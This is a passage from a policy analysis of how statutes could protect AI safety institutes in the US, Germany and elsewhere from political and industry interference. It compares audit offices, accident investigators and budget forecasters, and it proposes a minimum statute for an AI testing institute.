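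The bill would give developers firmer guarantees than it gives the testers. The centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. A developer might argue that the results of testing its unreleased model also count as its information, which would give it a veto over the report. The bill should say clearly that test results are not the developer's information.

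The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, although the law would expire after five years. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later. For 2026 Congress provided up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the Associated Press put that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Having a company it may test lobby for its budget is a little awkward for the centre, though it doesn't make the centre dependent on OpenAI.

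The House Science Committee reports that it approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to 0. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists a substitute text and several amendments adopted before the vote, so some of these details may have changed. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, showed no roll-call vote by the full House as of late August. The centre's current name also differs from the one in the bill, which suggests that the bill had not become law by autumn.

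The broader Great American AI Act, the draft that would have the centre license private verifiers, treats the director the same way. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The verifiers would report their audits to the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A Secretary who could dismiss the director at will would therefore have considerable influence over who audits the developers and over the government's own tests.

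### The president's power to dismiss

Congress might not be able to protect the director from dismissal. Article II of the US Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president but does not specify who may dismiss officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could remove a postmaster.

Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court allowed this limit because it saw the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive.

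Dozens of agencies came to have similar protections. The Court followed *Humphrey's Executor* in 1958 but later narrowed it. Ballotpedia cites *Seila Law* (2020) and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), in which the Court rejected protection for the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. By then the Court recognised only two exceptions to the president's power to remove officials at will. One was for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power. The other was for "inferior officers" (those who work under a more senior official) with limited duties and no policymaking role.

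In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in a letter that did not allege misconduct. The letter described her service as "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Lower courts ordered her reinstatement because of *Humphrey's Executor*.

On 29 June 2026, four days after the committee vote on the AI bill, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that anyone else who exercises it must answer to the president, and that the president can ensure this only by being able to dismiss them. The Court considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies to be executive, and therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

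Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the historical evidence was much less clear and that the ruling would cause "chaos" because it left so many questions open. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. It referred to the central bank's distinct history, and an AI institute founded in 2023 has no such history to rely on. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls the *Cook* ruling narrow, since the administration's mistake was not letting the governor argue her case.

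### Could Congress still give an evaluator European-style tenure?

If an American evaluator could block a model's release or fine its developer, Congress almost certainly could not protect the evaluator's leaders from dismissal by the president. According to the Court, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, as the evaluator would by blocking a release.

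A body that only tests what models can do and reports the results has a better chance, because it doesn't order anyone to do anything. As Gibson Dunn points out, the Court accepted that some offices may have no executive power, and it did not define the limits of that power.

However, the earlier exception for expert bodies came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Court overruled anything that was left of that judgment. The centre would also be a poor test case in its present form because it represents American interests abroad, which looks very much like executive work. Congress would have a stronger case if it protected an evaluator that only tested models and published the results.

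A statute might also let the Commerce Secretary dismiss the director only for incapacity or misconduct. Because the Secretary would appoint the director under the House bill, the director would probably be an inferior officer at most. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, and *Slaughter* did not explicitly address them. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the new reasoning may allow the president to remove such officers directly, and may even affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. The clause's effect would remain uncertain until a president ignored it and a court ruled.

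Congress could also place the evaluator in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and whose head serves a 15-year term. The Court left open whether the president's removal power extends to legislative branch agencies. Placing the evaluator there looks like the safest route to a protected term, but it could only report, not enforce, and would depend on the executive for much of the classified information it needed.

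The Congressional Research Service suggests three safeguards that don't depend on tenure: Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present for any decision, and votes that need more than a simple majority. These would make it harder for a president to quickly take control of an evaluator, but they could also stop the evaluator from working. If a five-member board needed four members present and the Senate left two seats empty, the board could not approve any report.

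European law has tended to require bodies with a lot of power over people or companies, such as data protection authorities, to be the most independent, while American constitutional law now allows those bodies the least independence. An evaluator without enforcement powers is the only kind that might satisfy both systems.

### Germany starts with two existing authorities

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Germany had endorsed the idea of such institutes at a summit in Seoul more than two years earlier (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). According to Wählisch, the plan attracted wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's financial system.

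In its first phase the institute is "virtual", meaning it relies on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the network regulator, BNetzA, covers safety. A digital ministry spokesperson reportedly said in early August that this initial setup was already operating, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August. It is based in Berlin, reportedly because the government wanted it nearby.

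The government plans to expand the institute in a second phase but has not settled its exact scope, final location or legal form. In July it told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

The EU judgments against Germany, including the one on BNetzA's energy work, don't protect the AI testers, because no EU law requires Germany to have an AI safety institute. The institute's national security role moves it even further from EU law, since Pralle and colleagues note that national security remains each member state's own responsibility. BNetzA may therefore employ AI testers who lack the protection EU law gives to the independence of its energy officials.

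In its August announcement, the government also asks the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks. This is much milder than the American centre's duty to resist foreign regulation, and a fair assessment of a technology may well include its benefits. Still, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, would leave competitiveness and data centres to other parts of government. Bitkom argues that a narrow mission would help the institute resist political capture. The argument is good, and more notable because it comes from an industry group.

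### Will developers trust an institute tied to enforcers?

Both authorities in the nucleus also enforce the law. BNetzA has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany, and the BSI has its own powers over information security. The government describes the institute as non-regulatory, but for now the institute's work depends on people from these two authorities.

Pralle and colleagues explain why this could discourage cautious developers from giving the institute access. If a developer voluntarily let the institute test an unreleased model and the testers found weak safeguards, BNetzA might learn of this and ask the European Commission to use its enforcement powers. The developer might then be fined because it had cooperated. To prevent this, they suggest that the institute share only general findings with BNetzA and the BSI, without details about particular developers.

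The worry is plausible, although there is no documented case of a developer refusing the German institute for this reason. The industry groups that raise it also have an interest in keeping test results from enforcers. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies. A developer that withheld a model from German testers would still not escape the law, because the AI Office can demand access itself.

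A complete separation could also be dangerous. If the testers found that a model could help attackers shut down an electricity grid, BNetzA, which regulates those grids, would need to know which model it was. Wählisch argues that the institute's research may change nothing without a formal route from evaluation to action. A better rule would keep developers' information confidential in ordinary cases and require the institute to warn the responsible authority about any serious and urgent danger.

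The American bill solves the developers' problem more bluntly, by banning every level of government from using their information to regulate them. A developer could then report a flaw to the centre and argue that regulators are no longer allowed to act on it. Germany should not copy that clause.

### A company with one shareholder

Pralle and colleagues suggest turning the institute into a GmbH, a German limited liability company, owned entirely by the federal government. Bitkom recommends the same. The model is SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds high-risk inventions and has had its own statute since 2023.

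SPRIND's main attraction is its freedom to hire. German rules normally prevent federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND's statute lets the company make exceptions for compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry over 30% of its yearly federal funding, which would suit an institute whose computing needs can change within months.

A company would also have its own employees, unlike the Austrian data protection commission. Its testers would depend less on outside officials for their careers than testers on loan from BNetzA or the BSI.

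Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. It would release the money in stages as the institute recruited leading experts, to keep the government from paying for an institute that can't attract talent. But whoever decided whether the recruits were good enough would have power over the budget.

The larger problem is that the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have comprehensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues present these powers as a way to keep the institute democratically accountable. The powers seem reasonable for a company that funds inventions, but for one that tests AI models, they combine the power over decisions that the EU Court rejected in the German data protection case with the broad right to information that it rejected in the Austrian one.

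German company law also lets shareholders dismiss a managing director at any time, unless the articles of association restrict this. The director of a GmbH could therefore have less job security than a civil servant, even though the company would have its own legal personality, employees and bank account.

The company's articles could limit both instructions and dismissal, but a sole shareholder can rewrite them. A statute would be harder to change, and the company would need one anyway to be exempt from the pay rules. It could also ban instructions about tests and findings and give the director a fixed term. Germany's federal data protection commissioner already has both protections. The Bundestag also does not have to work around a ruling like *Slaughter*.

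### How the two institutes score

In the table, "fails" means that the law allows a kind of influence that the stricter European rulings would prohibit, whether or not anyone has used it. The German scores are for the first phase, and a good statute could change most of them. The American centre does better on access mainly because most of the leading developers are American. Germany has to rely on voluntary cooperation and on whatever partner institutes abroad will share.

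| Test | American centre (CAISSI) | German institute (DE-AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Fails: no statute protects its findings, and the administration reportedly halted reports on leading models | Fails: no statute protects its findings, and a state-owned company could still receive instructions |
| Tenure | Fails: one director lasted less than a week, and the House bill as introduced sets no term | Fails: no statute gives its leaders a fixed term |
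| Appearance | Fails: it tests American models and also defends American technology against foreign regulation | Doubtful: it works close to ministries and must assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks |
| Budget | Partly passes: Congress sets a public figure, but only up to $10 million for 2026 | Unsettled: outside proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year |
| Access | Partly passes: voluntary, but most leading developers are in the same country | Weak: voluntary, and developers may distrust its ties to enforcers |

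## Legal designs that could pass, and what they cost

The British, American and German institutes fail many of the European tests because no statute protects them. A legislature could model one on the many laws that already govern other public bodies that examine governments and large companies. These laws specify who appoints and can dismiss the head, and who controls the money, the evidence and the report.

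### Four bodies and their clauses

Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office, checks whether government departments spend public money well. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the prime minister can propose an auditor only with the agreement of the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, and the House of Commons then votes. The auditor serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament. No part of the auditor's pay may depend on performance. For two years after leaving, a former auditor may not take a government post or work for an organisation that the office audits.

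According to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), the auditor decides whether, when and how often to examine value for money. Section 8 of the National Audit Act, *Right to obtain documents and information* (1983), gives the auditor access to the documents needed for an examination and to explanations from whoever holds them. But section 6 of the *National Audit Act 1983* (1983) does not entitle the auditor to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. The auditor can report that a department wasted £50 million on a computer system, but not that it should have had a different policy.

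Data protection authorities have comparable protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, but unlike the auditor, they can order companies and ministries to stop using data.

Among EU agencies, the European Food Safety Authority does the work most like an AI institute's. It assesses risks in food, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to allow. Its founding regulation of 2002 gives the director little security of tenure, because a majority of the board may remove the director and the text lists no grounds. But AI legislation should copy one of the regulation's rules. Since 2021, companies have had to notify the agency when they commission a study to support an application, so they can't quietly drop a study that goes badly. A similar rule for AI would make developers register each outside evaluation before it starts.

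The table adds the German air accident investigator, which is the most useful of the four for an institute inside a ministry.

| Clause | Audit office (UK) | Air accident investigator (Germany) | Data protection authority (EU) | Food safety agency (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commons vote on a name that the prime minister and a committee chair agree | No special procedure | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body, by a transparent procedure | Its board, from the Commission's list |
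| Removal | Vote of both Houses | No special protection | Serious misconduct or loss of qualifications | Majority of the board, no grounds listed |
| Instruction | Complete discretion | None on investigations, and staff must not obey any | None from anybody | Must act independently, but others can request opinions |
| Budget | MPs review the request | Enough to do the job, under EU law | Separate and public | Part of the EU budget |
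| Access | Documents and explanations | Site, wreckage, recorders and company files | Personal data and premises | Companies' studies, and its own |
| Publication | The auditor decides | Every investigation ends with a published report | Annual report, and opinions when it chooses | Opinions, including minority views |

The audit office has the best protection, but part of its strength comes from examining government departments, which can't move abroad or refuse to deal with Parliament. An AI developer can move abroad and, without an access law, can largely avoid dealing with Parliament.

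### Accident investigators inside a ministry

A body inside government may be independent enough if a statute bars instructions on its findings. German air accident investigators have worked under this arrangement since 1998. Before then, they belonged first to the aviation authority and later to the transport ministry, though they remained attached to the authority.

The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Untersuchung von Unfällen und Störungen* (1998), created a separate bureau within the ministry's area of responsibility. The ministry would choose the bureau's location, organise it, and supervise its staff and technical work. But nobody could instruct the bureau on whether to open an investigation, on the investigation's content or extent, or on the report and safety recommendations, and the bureau was not to follow any such instruction.

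That last rule is better than a simple ban because an official who gives in to a minister also breaks the law. An official who wants to refuse therefore has a strong legal reason to do so.

In 2026 the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, described the bureau as still directly under the ministry and free from instructions on its investigations. It called the ministry's role legal supervision, which checks whether the bureau obeys the law and is narrower than the technical supervision in the 1998 bill.

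EU law now requires this kind of protection in every member state. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) bars air accident investigators from taking instructions from anybody and gives them "unrestricted authority over the conduct of the safety investigations". They must investigate every accident and serious incident the regulation covers, apart from some minor ones, so a minister can't persuade them to skip an awkward investigation. The regulation does not require them to leave the ministry.

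Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport. Britain kept Regulation 996/2010 when it left the EU, and the preamble to the British text calls for an independent authority to avoid conflicts of interest and external interference. British law therefore already gives plane crash investigators inside a ministry the protection that the country's AI testers lack.

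Of the European tests, the German bureau would probably satisfy *Tunç*, because it publishes its reports and outsiders can examine them. It would fail the standard for data protection authorities, since the ministry organises the bureau and its director has no protected term. It is harder to say whether it would satisfy the Polish rail judgment, because the German transport ministry also supervises the company that runs air traffic control, much as the Polish minister controlled the main rail infrastructure manager. The ban on instructions helps, but a director whose career depends on the ministry might still hesitate to blame that company for a collision.

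Austria's law has a similar gap. According to JUSLINE's *§ 3 UnfUG Organisation der Sicherheitsuntersuchungsstelle des Bundes*, no one outside the investigation body can give the country's accident investigators binding instructions. The head of the body still can, so a minister with influence over the head could influence the investigators too.

So a body that investigates and reports can stay inside a ministry, but a ban on instructions isn't enough to protect it. Crash investigators also have an advantage over AI institutes, because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed and people notice if no report follows, while outsiders may never know if an AI institute skips a test.

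### What the budget forecasters add

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has much of the protection that the accident investigators lack. It forecasts the economy and the public finances, and a gloomy forecast can ruin a chancellor's plans. It acts on behalf of the Crown, its staff are civil servants and the Treasury funds it, so it is about as embedded in government as a body with its own legal personality can be.

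The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act* gives the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) "complete discretion" over its main duty, within a few stated limits. The Treasury may issue guidance, for example on when forecasts are due, but must publish a draft 28 days before putting it to Parliament. The guidance cannot cover the OBR's forecasting methods. Germany's energy regulator had no such protection in national law. An AI institute would need the same protection for its test protocols.

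The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair, and can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds. The OBR must publish every report it makes under its main duty.

A rule like the OBR's 2024 amendment could help keep skipped tests from going unnoticed. Before announcing a large tax or spending measure, the government must ask the OBR for a report that takes it into account. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and estimate the measure's cost without being asked. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. Under a similar rule for AI, a ministry that wanted to put a frontier model into every benefits office would have to request a test first. If it didn't, the institute would inform Parliament and run the test anyway.

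The OBR has weaknesses too. The Treasury pays it whatever the Treasury considers appropriate, and members can hope for a second five-year term. Parliament can also change the OBR's duties. The Finance Act 2026 reduced the required assessments of whether the government is meeting its fiscal target from two a year to one. No statute can prevent a government with a majority from making such a change, but the government has to make it in public.

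### The limit on EU agencies

If the EU turned the AI Office into a separate agency, as the European Parliament wanted in 2023, it could delegate to the agency only clearly defined executive powers whose use courts can check against objective criteria. The Court of Justice set this limit in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), after an Italian steelmaker contested a demand for payment under a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two outside bodies run the scheme. The Court held that an institution may not delegate wide discretion to make policy, because responsibility would then pass to a body that the treaty had not entrusted with it.

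The limit is less strict than it sounds. Britain later challenged a power that let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power in 2014 because legislation set precise conditions for using it and courts could review each decision.

*Meroni* would hardly affect an EU agency that only tested models and published the results, since reporting measurements isn't making policy. The agency could perhaps also order a developer to fix a defect under tightly drafted conditions. It could not have open-ended power to decide how much catastrophic risk Europe should accept. For those decisions, the agency could give an opinion and the Commission could decide, which is how the EU approves many medicines. This would also separate the testers from the commissioners who promote AI and negotiate trade,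 while leaving the final decision with the commissioners.

### A minimum statute for an AI institute

With the following clauses, an institute that tests models and reports on them could remain in a ministry.

| Clause in plain words | Risk it answers |
|---|---|
| The institute exists by law, and only the legislature may close it, merge it or change its tasks. | A prime minister abolishes it by announcement |
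| Nobody outside may instruct it on whether to run a test, what to find or when to report. Staff must not obey such an instruction. | An order to change, delay or bury a finding |
| Ministers may publish priorities and decide how much risk to accept, but may not set test methods. | A test designed to give the right answer |
| A parliamentary committee must approve the director, who serves one six-year term. | A loyal appointee, or a director hoping for a second term |
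| The government may remove or transfer the director only for incapacity or misconduct, with the committee's consent. A reorganisation does not end the term. | Punishment for a report |
| The institute hires, assesses and assigns its own staff. | Testers who need the ministry's approval for promotion |
| It has a separate, public budget and needs no permission for individual purchases. | Hidden cuts and blocked tests |
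| Ministers receive finished reports and urgent warnings, but have no general right to see drafts. | Pressure through constant questions |
| Developers must give the institute the access it needs. | Refusal after a critical report |
| The institute must publish its findings. Someone outside the ministry and the developer decides what to withhold. | Silence |
| Testers hold no shares in developers, and senior staff wait two years before joining one. | Hope of a reward from the industry |
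| The state pays any damages if a developer sues over a test. | Intimidation |
| Ministers and developers must answer a serious warning in public within 90 days. | A warning that everyone ignores |
| Outside experts review the institute's work at least every five years, and it reports to the committee every year. | Poor work that nobody can challenge |

Most of these clauses have a precedent. The rule on damages comes from the audit office, where public funds cover the auditor and staff if someone successfully sues them for a breach of duty in an audit. The five-yearly review comes from the OBR. The 90-day reply comes from the EU's air accident regulation, which also requires anyone who takes no action on a safety recommendation to give reasons.

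A government that would accept only a few of the clauses should start with the ban on instructions, the director's protection and the duty to publish. A director who is safe in the job and has to publish can at least tell the public when a ministry withholds money or a developer withholds a model.

Some clauses have drawbacks even when they work. A poor director would be hard to replace for six years, which is a long time in AI. A ten-year term like the auditor's would be worse, since a director appointed ten years ago would have taken office before the first large chatbots existed. In the United States, Congress could copy most of the list but not the committee's veto over dismissal, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for postmasters in *Myers*.

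### Advising, testing, certifying and enforcing

Not every body needs the whole list, and some need more. It depends on what happens to other people because of its work.

| Task | Least protection that would do | Can a ministry host it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising ministers on risks | Freedom to give unwelcome advice, and public declarations of interests | Yes |
| Testing models and reporting | The minimum statute | Yes, if the ministry does not own or depend on a developer |
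| Certifying a model or company | The minimum statute, a certifier the developer did not choose, an outside check on the certifier and a right of appeal | Possible, but better outside |
| Enforcing rules and blocking releases | Complete independence and full review by a court | No, by the standard for data protection authorities |

A minister can discount bad advice or ask someone else. Testing needs more protection, because few people can repeat the work before a release.

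Certification needs more still, since customers and insurers may rely on a certificate without reading the report behind it. AI evaluation is also least ready for this task. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 the best practice reached only the first level, and the top two were not yet feasible. Even a perfectly independent certifier would therefore have to leave a lot out of its certificates. A certificate should state its level of assurance and lapse when the model changes in a way that undermines the findings.

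Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator should be able to conclude that there is not enough evidence for a verdict. If certification allows only a pass or a fail, a developer that withholds the worst evidence may pass because nobody can prove a failure. They would also let a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions on disputes over access.

Enforcement should also be separate from testing, as the British business committee's report suggests. In the United States, a president can now dismiss the heads of agencies that enforce the law, so Congress would have to rely more on the courts to restrain an enforcer and on a separate body to do the testing.

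### Do independent statutes produce independent bodies?

Political scientists have checked whether regulators with strong legal protection are independent in practice. The results are mixed.

Fabrizio Gilardi's widely used index scores a regulator's legal independence from 0 to 1 by averaging its scores on five subjects: its head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and organisation, and its powers. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005) compared 17 countries and seven sectors and found that economic regulators, especially those of utilities, tended to have more legal independence than regulators of matters such as food safety and the environment. Gilardi argued that governments give up control partly to convince investors that the rules will not change after they have invested. Governments have less of this incentive to make an AI safety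 institute independent, because its work mainly protects the public.

Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared formal independence with practice in a small group of Western European regulators, using evidence such as their dealings with politicians and the companies they regulated. Maggetti then looked for conditions that consistently went with independence in practice, and found that a strong statute was neither necessary nor sufficient. The regulator's age, its membership of European networks and the number of political actors who could block a change in the law had a decisive influence.

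Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop were more encouraging about statutes in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They used data on the appointment of chief executives at Western European agencies as a proxy for independence from politics, and found that formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence. The rule of law and the number of political actors with a veto also mattered.

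*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), a later study by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, complicates this. It examined 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were much more likely to be appointed when the agency had more formal independence. This makes sense, because a minister who can't control a regulator later has more reason to appoint an ally at the start.

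These studies contradict one another less than they seem to, because they measured independence in different ways. None covered AI institutes or measured whether the agencies' technical findings were right. Together they suggest that a statute helps but isn't enough to secure independence, and that requiring the committee's consent to the director's appointment makes a real difference. A three-year-old institute can't quickly gain the advantages of age, but it can work closely with its counterparts abroad, who would notice if its results suddenly became more favorable than theirs.

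### The case for staying inside government

There are good arguments for keeping AI institutes in ministries, and the best is probably access to classified information. To judge whether a model would help an attacker, testers need to know what real attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies hold much of that knowledge. A separate body can get security clearances, and the National Audit Office audits Britain's intelligence agencies from outside government. But any law that restricts disclosure overrides the OBR's legal right to information, and would surely override an AI institute's too. Intelligence officers may also tell a colleague things they would never put in a reply to an outside body. An institute that left government would probably lose some of this information.

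Speed is a weaker argument against a statute, because a government can start with a team in a ministry and legislate afterwards. Britain opened its institute in 2023 without waiting for Parliament to pass a bill, which might have taken a year or more. The OBR also began without a statute, in 2010, and the 2011 Act turned it into a legal body and let its existing members stay on. Once an institute exists, a ban on instructions doesn't slow its testing, but a detailed list of tasks in the statute could, so the tasks should be broad.

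Ministers also pay more attention to people they see every week. Burnham read the British institute's letter aloud to MPs, which a prime minister seldom does with a report from a distant agency. Even an institute with perfect legal protection could publish repeated warnings and have no effect. The 90-day reply requirement would make ministers respond, but they might still not take the warnings seriously.

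The evidence is mixed on whether leaving government gives an institute more freedom over pay. A determined minister can sometimes get exceptions for scarce specialists, while a separate body may still need approval for salaries, as the OBR does. In Germany, by contrast, supporters of a state-owned company want it partly because it could pay more. An embedded institute also shares its host's problems. Langevin (2024), in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role*, described leaky roofs and black mould at the agency that houses the American centre, and cited a finding that 63% of its research facilities fell below the Commerce Department's standard. Langevin favoured an outside foundation that could raise money for talented staff. Similar foundations for American health agencies have raised more than a billion dollars each. But the obvious donors to an AI institute's foundation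 would include developers and their shareholders, so it would need strict rules on whose money it took.

A separate institute would also have to pay for its own lawyers, recruiters and secure buildings. If it had only a hundred or so technical staff, these costs could take a noticeable share of its testing budget.

The democratic argument differs in that it applies to the clauses themselves, not just to leaving the ministry. Like Germany's objection in the 2010 data protection case, it rests on the fact that voters can't remove a protected official. That is a good reason to let politicians decide how much risk to accept, but not to let them decide what a test found. The audit office is a sensible model for separating the two, since the auditor reports on what happened and does not question the aims of policy. The OBR is not allowed to consider the effects of alternative policies. That rule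 would be too strict for AI, because an institute under it might be unable to report that a stronger safeguard would have stopped an attack.

Apart from the democratic one, these are arguments against moving an institute out of government, but only weak arguments against protecting it inside government. A director with a fixed term can still have an office near the prime minister's and read the same intelligence reports.

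### Who fills the space when ministers step back

Every clause that limits ministers' power over an institute gives developers more room to influence it. Ministers can put improper pressure on an institute, but they can also defend it, as when a British minister lobbied Washington to restore the institute's access to new models. An institute that gained full independence from government but still needed developers' permission to test their models might be less independent overall.

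The pressure would seldom be obvious. Developers have the models, much of the expertise and many of the jobs that testers might want next. The director of a separate institute might well talk most often to people who work for the companies under test. Kalkar and colleagues think a field that relies on the goodwill of a few companies is exposed to capture, meaning it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to examine. They point out that developers' priorities already shape which questions evaluators ask and what counts as credible evidence, so evaluation can look formally independent while taking place largely on developers' terms.

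The order of reform therefore matters. A government can protect the director and require publication immediately, because neither change makes the institute more dependent on developers. It should not move the institute out of the ministry until the law guarantees access to models and public money, from the budget or a compulsory levy on developers, pays for testing.

The EU regulation on air accident investigations limits the role of interested parties. The aviation authorities that approve aircraft and license pilots may send advisers, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions and receive the relevant documents. The advisers have no right to take part in meetings where investigators determine the causes or write the recommendations. An AI institute could treat a developer's engineers the same way. They would explain how the model works and help fix broken tests, then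 leave before the testers discussed what the results meant.

Someone also has to examine the institute. For private firms, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A state institute would need a similar overseer, because a minister who may not interfere with its findings can't also be responsible for checking whether they have become too favourable to developers. The five-yearly reviewers could repeat a sample of old tests, starting with those of models that passed and later caused harm.
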